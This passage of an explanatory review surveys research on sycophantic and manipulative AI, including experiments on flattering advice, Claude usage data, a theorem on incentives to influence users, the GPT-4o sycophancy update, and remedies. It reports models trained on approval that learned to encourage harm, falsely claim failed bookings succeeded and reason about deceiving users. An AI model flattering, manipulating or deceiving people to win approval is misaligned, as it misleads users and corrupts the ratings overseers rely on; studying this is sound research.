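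After the live chats, people whose AI had taken their side rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were about half a point less willing to apologise, try to put things right or change their own behaviour. They also rated the AI's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The effects on people's judgements were larger in the imagined disputes. About 50 per cent of participants who had received support apologised or admitted fault in messages they wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with 75 per cent of those who had received criticism.

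The groups clearly differed, but the difference doesn't show how much the flattering AI influenced people. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one AI to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The experiments had no neutral AI and no group that received no advice, so some of the gap may have arisen because the critical AI made people feel guilty. The researchers tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as support.

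It's also harder to say who was right in the live chats than in the imagined disputes, where readers had agreed about who was at fault, although those readers could share their community's prejudices. A participant in a live chat who had refused to lend money to an unreliable cousin might have been right to feel justified, and in that case the critical AI would have been the misleading one.

Even with these limits, the results show why a high rating is weak evidence that advice about a conflict is good. People often seek advice because they might be wrong, and an adviser who always agrees can't help them find out. Yet participants called the flattering AI "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. They didn't know that the researchers had fixed its opinion in advance, so their praise doesn't show that they accepted how it had influenced them. The other person in the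 conflict may also miss out on an apology, and the user's approval can't make up for that.

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, researchers told some participants that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had, although AI systems had written all the replies. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but the reply affected their judgements just as much. Disclosing that an AI wrote a reply may therefore reduce approval without reducing influence. It also omits the most important fact here, that the adviser would have agreed with almost anything.

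Cheng and colleagues did explain this to participants at the end of the live chats, and told them whether their AI had been set up to agree or disagree. By then, participants had given all their ratings. The researchers suggest that people's preferences may change once they can see the flattery, much as someone may lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere, but they did not test this idea.

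### Thumbs up in ordinary use

Experiments can establish cause and effect, but they last minutes and use situations researchers have designed. To see what happens in ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

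The researchers used Claude models to classify the conversations and checked a sample against human judgements. They first looked for potential disempowerment, such as an AI confirming a doubtful suspicion or a user leaving moral judgements or personal decisions to it. They then looked for signs of actual harm.

Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in about one conversation in 2,000, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in about one in 5,500. These figures are probably too low, because users who regret following an AI's advice don't always return to the chat to say so. In some of the worst cases, users came to believe that they were under surveillance or had uncovered a vast fraud. Some ended relationships, confronted people or lost money as a result. In conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, the AI seldom invented a plot. It more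 often agreed with a suspicion the user already had, and the user then built on its agreement.

| Rated conversations with | Share of thumbs up compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs of value judgements or actions against the user's own values | Lower |

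The difference between the last two rows matters for Bob. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that the AI had written, and regretted it almost at once. One typical complaint was "it wasn't me". The AI had affected what these users did, but they still had the values they needed to see that the message was wrong for them. Users who had adopted a false belief judged the conversation partly by that belief, and most of them said they still believed it and expressed no regret.

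Whether users approve may therefore be a better warning of harmful influence when the AI leaves their standards of judgement alone than when it changes them. Among the rated conversations, users who gave a thumbs up were slightly more likely to have adopted a false belief, though nearly all conversations showed no sign of this. Developers can still learn from ratings that users like a new feature or dislike a wordy answer, but they can't expect to find people like Bob through complaints.

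Some of this difference in ratings may come from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognised actions against a user's values partly by expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. A user who sent a disastrous message and cheerfully defended it might not have appeared in the third row. The researchers recognised false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied people.

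This objection is weaker against the first row, because the researchers could identify potential for harm without relying on a user's regret or gratitude. But a direct answer to someone who asks an AI whether to leave a partner may be good advice. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. Users also chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer to the same question.

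Satisfied users' remarks come closer to endorsement than anything in the experiments. Someone who says that the AI has opened their eyes is approving of a change in themselves, not only of a pleasant conversation. These users were sincere but, by the researchers' classification, wrong. They had not learned how the AI had come to agree with them, so their gratitude shows what endorsement looks like before users are told this.

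### A change in whom people turn to

Approval looks unreliable when the user's new belief is false, partly because the belief can be checked against a fact. The 28-day experiment in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* is harder to interpret because it found a change in preference. The researchers, working with OpenAI, asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the experiment, participants were asked whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could say yes to both.

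| Topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The preferences of people who discussed non-personal topics with ChatGPT hardly changed, so a month of using the product was probably not enough to cause the shift without more personal conversation. Because this group also used ChatGPT, it doesn't show how preferences would have changed without it. The results come from the 981 of 2,539 enrolled people who met the study's requirements, and those who kept up a daily chat for a month may have been unusually receptive. The researchers also relied on what participants said they would choose and did not track whom they actually turned to.

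Two shorter experiments reported with it suggest that the influence can work even when people don't especially enjoy it. Participants said whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Those who wanted an AI and got one gave the best ratings. Those who wanted a human but got an AI mostly rated the conversation no better than people rated talking to a human. Yet they too were more likely to choose an AI next time than similar people who had talked to a human.

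Perhaps they had learned something. Talking to the AI raised their opinion of how much emotional support it could offer, while people who had chosen a human and got one found the stranger less supportive than they had expected. The hindsight argument is most plausible in a case like this. If an AI turns out to be kinder than someone thought, it is reasonable for them to be more willing to talk to it, and their later preference is better informed than the earlier one.

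But the month-long experiment also suggests another explanation. Participants were more likely to prefer an AI afterwards, and less likely to choose a human, if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings or expressed affection or empathy. These are correlations, so people who were already growing attached to the AI may have drawn more warmth from it. The AI may also have taught people what it can do, or made ordinary friends seem less patient by comparison. Someone who switched because their friends seemed less patient might be content with the AI and still wish they hadn't drifted away from those friends.

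The researchers measured participants' preference but not what they thought of having acquired it. A person who now prefers talking to an AI might call this a relief or a worrying habit. The table would show the same result in either case, but the reasons for concern would be very different.

### What researchers have not asked

None of these results shows how many people would approve of the change in themselves if they knew how it had happened and had lived with it for a while. The table lists how close each line of research has come to measuring this.

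| Subject of the research | What participants rated or reported | Latest measurement | Endorsement after full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting conspiracy theories | The AI and the belief | Belief after a correction in the same session | Not reported |
| Taking the user's side | The AI and their own conduct | Just after the chat, before the explanation | Not reported |
| Ordinary use of Claude | The conversation | Whenever the user rated it | Not reported |
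| Emotional support | Their preferred listener | After 28 days | Not reported |

More detailed questions about behaviour would not fill this gap by themselves. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 1,272 people talk to one of four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Their answers show whether they would stand by a view in public, which is a stronger commitment than rating it on a slider. But someone can defend an opinion to their friends and still object when they discover how they were led to it.

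The first step would be easy because the researchers who studied conspiracy theories and sycophantic advice already explain to participants at the end what the AI was doing. They could then ask, "Knowing this, are you glad that the conversation changed your view?" They would also need to ask for reasons, as Harman advises. Some participants would have to receive the explanation without a second AI arguing against the new view, so that researchers could separate the effects of the explanation from those of further persuasion.

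Researchers could then contact the same people after six months and ask again whether they approve of the change. They would also need a comparison group that the AI had never tried to influence. If people in the comparison group were just as glad to have kept their old views, the first group's approval would not count in favour of the change, for the reason Howard gives about choices people would be glad of either way.

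Researchers could also ask participants, beforehand and at the end, which methods of influence they accept. The answers would help show whether the conversation had changed participants' standards as well as their opinions.

To be ethical, the experiment would have to avoid giving people lasting beliefs that might harm them. Tastes in music, hobbies or ways of spending a free evening would be safer to study, and an AI can influence them all without lying. The results might not apply to Bob, since it is easier to forgive an AI for a new interest in jazz than for a false belief about the government. But they would show how often people who are happy with a change become unhappy with it when they learn what caused it.

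## What training on user approval rewards

A developer can use Bob's thumbs up to evaluate a finished AI system. If the developer also trains the system on it, the training makes whatever earned the thumbs up more common, including any influence on Bob that helped produce it. The system learns to satisfy the preferences Bob has when the training method collects his evaluation, which may differ from those he had before the system influenced him.

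Carroll and colleagues compare common training methods with the rules for scoring Bob by his earlier or later self:

| Training method | Whose evaluation it uses | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender system trained on clicks over many steps | The user at each moment | Real-time reward |
| RLHF with ratings of finished answers | A rater who has just read the answer | Final reward, or myopic reward |
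| Reward model learned once and then optimised | The person before the optimised system reaches them | Initial reward |
| Reward model retrained from time to time | The person after earlier versions have influenced them | Initial reward, restarted each round |

Myopic reward counts only the next step. RLHF resembles myopic reward because raters usually judge one answer at a time. It also resembles final reward because raters judge each answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

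These matches depend on simplifications. A click shows that a headline attracted someone, not that they were glad to have read the article. A reward model usually combines ratings from many people, so it doesn't represent any one person's earlier or later self.

Paid raters are also often not the users the system will affect. If a paid rater reads an answer to Bob's question, training rewards the model for pleasing the rater, not directly for changing Bob's views. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users rate their own conversations, what they write may reveal how to win them over. Companies still have reasons to train on users' ratings, which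 cost nothing to collect and can help them personalise a product and increase its use.

### How far ahead the system plans

A system that plans over many steps can accept a low score now to make the user easier to please later. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about this for real-time reward. It covers deterministic cases with two cognitive states, where a particular action permanently moves the person from θ_before to θ_after.

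Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average real-time reward per step if the AI follows policy π from state s with the person in cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state, s′ the state just after the change, and π₀ any policy that never causes the change.

- **Condition:** for some policy π, r̄(π, s′, θ_after) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_before) > ε, where ε is a positive number and the maximum is over all π₀
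- **Result:** if the number of steps H is large enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person

If the average score after the change is higher than the best average possible without it, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by causing the change. Causing it lowers the total score by a limited amount, while the gain grows with every later step. In Bob's case, the gain exceeded the loss at the third step.

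The theorem doesn't show that the change is bad. A child who learns to read may enjoy later visits to the library more, so a tutor that maximised real-time reward would have the same kind of incentive to teach her.

The argument also holds against the objection that scores from a person's different selves have no common scale. A recommender system counts every click equally, whichever version of Bob makes it, and training maximises those counts.

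Shortening the training horizon can help. If training episodes last five steps, the system can't carry out a form of influence that takes ten. It also has less time to make up for any reward it loses by influencing the user. But a short horizon can also leave out losses that the influence causes later, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with clickbait.

Suppose a reader who trusts a news feed scores ordinary news at 10 and clickbait at 15. One clickbait story disillusions her, after which she scores news at 6 and clickbait at 5. A myopic system, which maximises only her score for the current step, shows her the clickbait at once. If she stays disillusioned, its total over ten steps is at most 69, compared with 100 for showing only news. A system that looks two steps ahead would start with news, because news followed by clickbait scores 25 and the reverse order scores 21. If it replanned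 at every step, it would keep putting the clickbait off. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Also, a short horizon protects Bob only if he gives his evaluation before he is influenced. If the system asks him after he has read the conspiracy theories, it is rewarded for converting him even within a single step, as it was under final reward.

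It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Each version of a chatbot might learn only from ratings of single answers, while the company decides which version to keep based on how much people use it over several weeks. The company's choice then favours versions with longer-term effects on users, even though no version planned those effects.

### What models learned from simulated users

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. The incentive depends on the objective and the person's likely reactions, so it can exist without the AI intending anything. Training can make soothing answers more common because they scored well, even if the model has no plan for Alice. Training may also fail to find a policy that influences her, so researchers have to test what models learn.

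In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained language models on user approval, working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version and trained it on those rated especially high or low. They used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

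| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | To encourage it, including drug use and violence |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a harmful act the user was considering | The user's good experience after going ahead | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
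| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The advice setting is the closest to Bob's case, though Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic. Users began undecided, the model influenced what they did, and they judged the rest of the conversation more favorably because of it. In the therapy and political settings, users mostly rewarded the model for supporting what they already wanted or believed. In the booking setting, they approved because they didn't know what had happened, and a real customer would presumably stop approving after finding out at the airport.

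A model can learn from such ratings even when few users give them. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the harmful encouragement.

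Two precautions worked only partly. Adding general safety examples, even as 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it stopped the model from lying about bookings and led it to discourage users from booking instead.

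The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. In this reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it quite often proposed deceiving the user for that purpose. Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches an answer, and they draw no firm conclusion about whether the model intended to manipulate users.

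These experiments show that training on flawed approval can produce manipulation, but they don't measure how often it does so in real products. The researchers chose settings in which bad behaviour would be rewarded, and their largest model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, is small by today's standards. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and harm wasn't clearly greater than with one or two steps. The experiments therefore didn't show the danger that the theorem predicts for long horizons, perhaps because the training method was too weak to reveal it.

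### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went by the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

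Simon Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Training on such feedback rewards pleasant answers in roughly the way that optimizing for clicks rewards sensational headlines.

The episode is better evidence about real products than a simulation, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback was also among the signals the company monitored in the two days before it decided to act. OpenAI didn't report whether users' beliefs or preferences had changed, so the case shows that approval can favour a flattering model, but not that the flattery produced the approval by changing people's standards.

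OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before future releases and be willing to block a release over a model's behaviour even if users rated the model well. Users' approval would still count as evidence, but OpenAI would no longer put it ahead of its testers' judgment.

### How strongly ratings favour agreement

Later research makes the simple story, in which people reward flattery and models learn to flatter, look incomplete. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't, let r be the learned reward, and let β be how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. In an idealised version of RLHF, for any given question:

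- **Change in the rate of agreement** = Cov(A, e^(βr)) ÷ Z

The covariance is over the answers the model would have given before this training, and Z is a positive number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones. If the model never agreed with the false belief before, this kind of training can't make it start.

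Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers also had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of answers, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others.

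Much of the agreement may also come from earlier stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage, using three measures of sycophancy. After learning from example answers, the models already had at least 92 per cent of their sycophancy score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

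The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Many of the example answers also came from larger models that had already undergone preference training, so the tendency to agree may still have originated in human ratings. Even so, a developer can't assume that removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training will remove flattery.

It also matters who gives the ratings. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences. They took how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival and subtracted how often it was less agreeable.

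| Collection | All claims | False or unjustified moral and personal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF, rated by crowdworkers | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, rated by people using the site | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment, rated by people in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the question themselves, since they may believe the mistake in it. The large figure for Chatbot Arena is consistent with this conjecture, but the collections differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't confirm it.

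Giving a model information about the user can make it agree with them more, without any further training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases.

Agreeing with people is only one kind of influence, and it is unlikely to convert Bob, because a sycophantic assistant would tell natural Bob that he was right about conspiracy theorists. It would be more likely to keep believer Bob a believer, or to assure Charlie that his unhealthy patterns of thought made sense. Research on sycophancy therefore more directly supports the worry that training on approval entrenches people's views than the worry that it reverses them.

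### A preference model that was nearly neutral

Sharma and colleagues tested a broader set of behaviours, including making personal decisions for the user. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 3,600 conversations in which the next answer could disempower someone, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers sampled up to 32 of these and selected the one that a preference model scored highest. A preference model is a reward model trained on comparisons between answers, and this one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers then checked whether the selected answers were more disempowering as the sample grew.

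Choosing by this preference model did not much change the share of disempowering answers, even though users had given conversations with disempowering potential more thumbs up than average. Something in how the developer collected or combined preferences seems to have removed most of that tendency. The result counts against the simplest form of the worry, that any model of human preferences will push an assistant towards taking over people's judgement.

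The result is only partly reassuring, because the preference model didn't steer the assistant away from such answers either. An average near zero could also result from opposite effects on different questions, like those Shapira and colleagues found. The AI system that classified the answers sometimes treated similar ones differently, which could have hidden a real effect. Picking the best of 32 answers leaves the assistant itself unchanged, whereas long training can teach it to give answers it would almost never have written before.

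### Asking after the consequences

One remedy is to have people rate advice later, once they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that avoids the wait. After a simulated customer acts on a chatbot's advice, another AI model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator sees that outcome before rating the advice. The chatbot then gains less by raising false hopes, because the evaluator no longer has to guess the outcome from what the chatbot said.

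They tested the method with 200 people in a simulated shop. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about the products. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the item.

| Chatbot's training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
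|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that stopped there would have learned nothing about which chatbot was misleading its customers.

Hindsight feedback gives authority to the later self, who has by then seen some results. It worked well here because the requirement, a television with 8K resolution, stayed fixed and could be checked objectively. If Bob's standard changes, a simulation of his next six months may only show that he is happy with his new beliefs and gives the AI the highest rating. A developer could instead show the simulated future to natural Bob, which would give authority to a better-informed earlier self. This might keep Derek away from poetry, but it could also lock in Bob's present dislike of views he would have good reason to adopt.

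The developer must also decide how far ahead to look. In the advice setting used by Williams and colleagues, users rated the advice after acting on it, but a pleasant first experience made bad advice look good. Alice might need to see her blood tests in five years rather than her mood next week. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long causal chains will need more elaborate simulations.

### Asking after disclosure

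A developer could also tell users what the AI did before asking them to rate it. In the booking setting, telling users that the booking tool had failed would probably stop the AI from being rewarded for lying about it. This also favours the later self's judgment, provided the user knows how the AI influenced them.

If disclosure is used in training, however, the AI would get the most reward by influencing people in ways they still approve of once they know how it influenced them. It might do this through honest persuasion, but it could also teach Bob to excuse forgery. The developer would have to keep the AI from writing its own disclosures, since training would otherwise reward it for describing its methods flatteringly.

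### Judges the AI has not influenced

Someone other than Bob could rate his conversation. This gives authority to an outsider, and the AI no longer gets a better score for converting Bob just because he is pleased. The outsider could also consider the pharmacist whom Bob might harass.

But a judge who reads the conversation sees the same arguments as Bob, so a convincing forged memo may convince the judge too. Williams and colleagues cite research in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Judges could do better if they could check sources and see what the AI did behind the scenes, such as the failed booking. They would still know less than Alice about how much her worries weigh on her.

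Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They prove that, for a given strength of training, the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its earlier level also changes the model's behaviour as little as possible. Someone must still decide which beliefs are false, and the method needs a reliable detector of agreement. A model might learn to endorse Bob's theory through hints that the detector could miss.

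### Training on written principles

Developers can also have people or AI systems judge answers against written principles, such as that an assistant must not deceive users or exploit their weaknesses. The judge then evaluates answers mainly by the developer's standards. One advantage is that a rule against forgery still applies after Bob has stopped minding forgery.

Training a model on general principles can increase inappropriate agreement when a judge turns those principles into scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose scoring guides emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness or social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when it was trained with matching guides that played those values down. The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values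 shifted agreement in both directions. *Position* (2026) describes how comforting a frightened person can turn into confirming that their fears are true.

More specific principles would help with that, such as telling the judge to reward comfort but not agreement with an unsupported claim, though the judge might still miss some cases. When Williams and colleagues gave their filtering model a list of principles, it did no better overall than when they simply told it to look for harm. The judge also has to notice that a principle applies, which is difficult when an assistant casually asks whether the user really wants to visit New York in this weather and never mentions that the booking failed.
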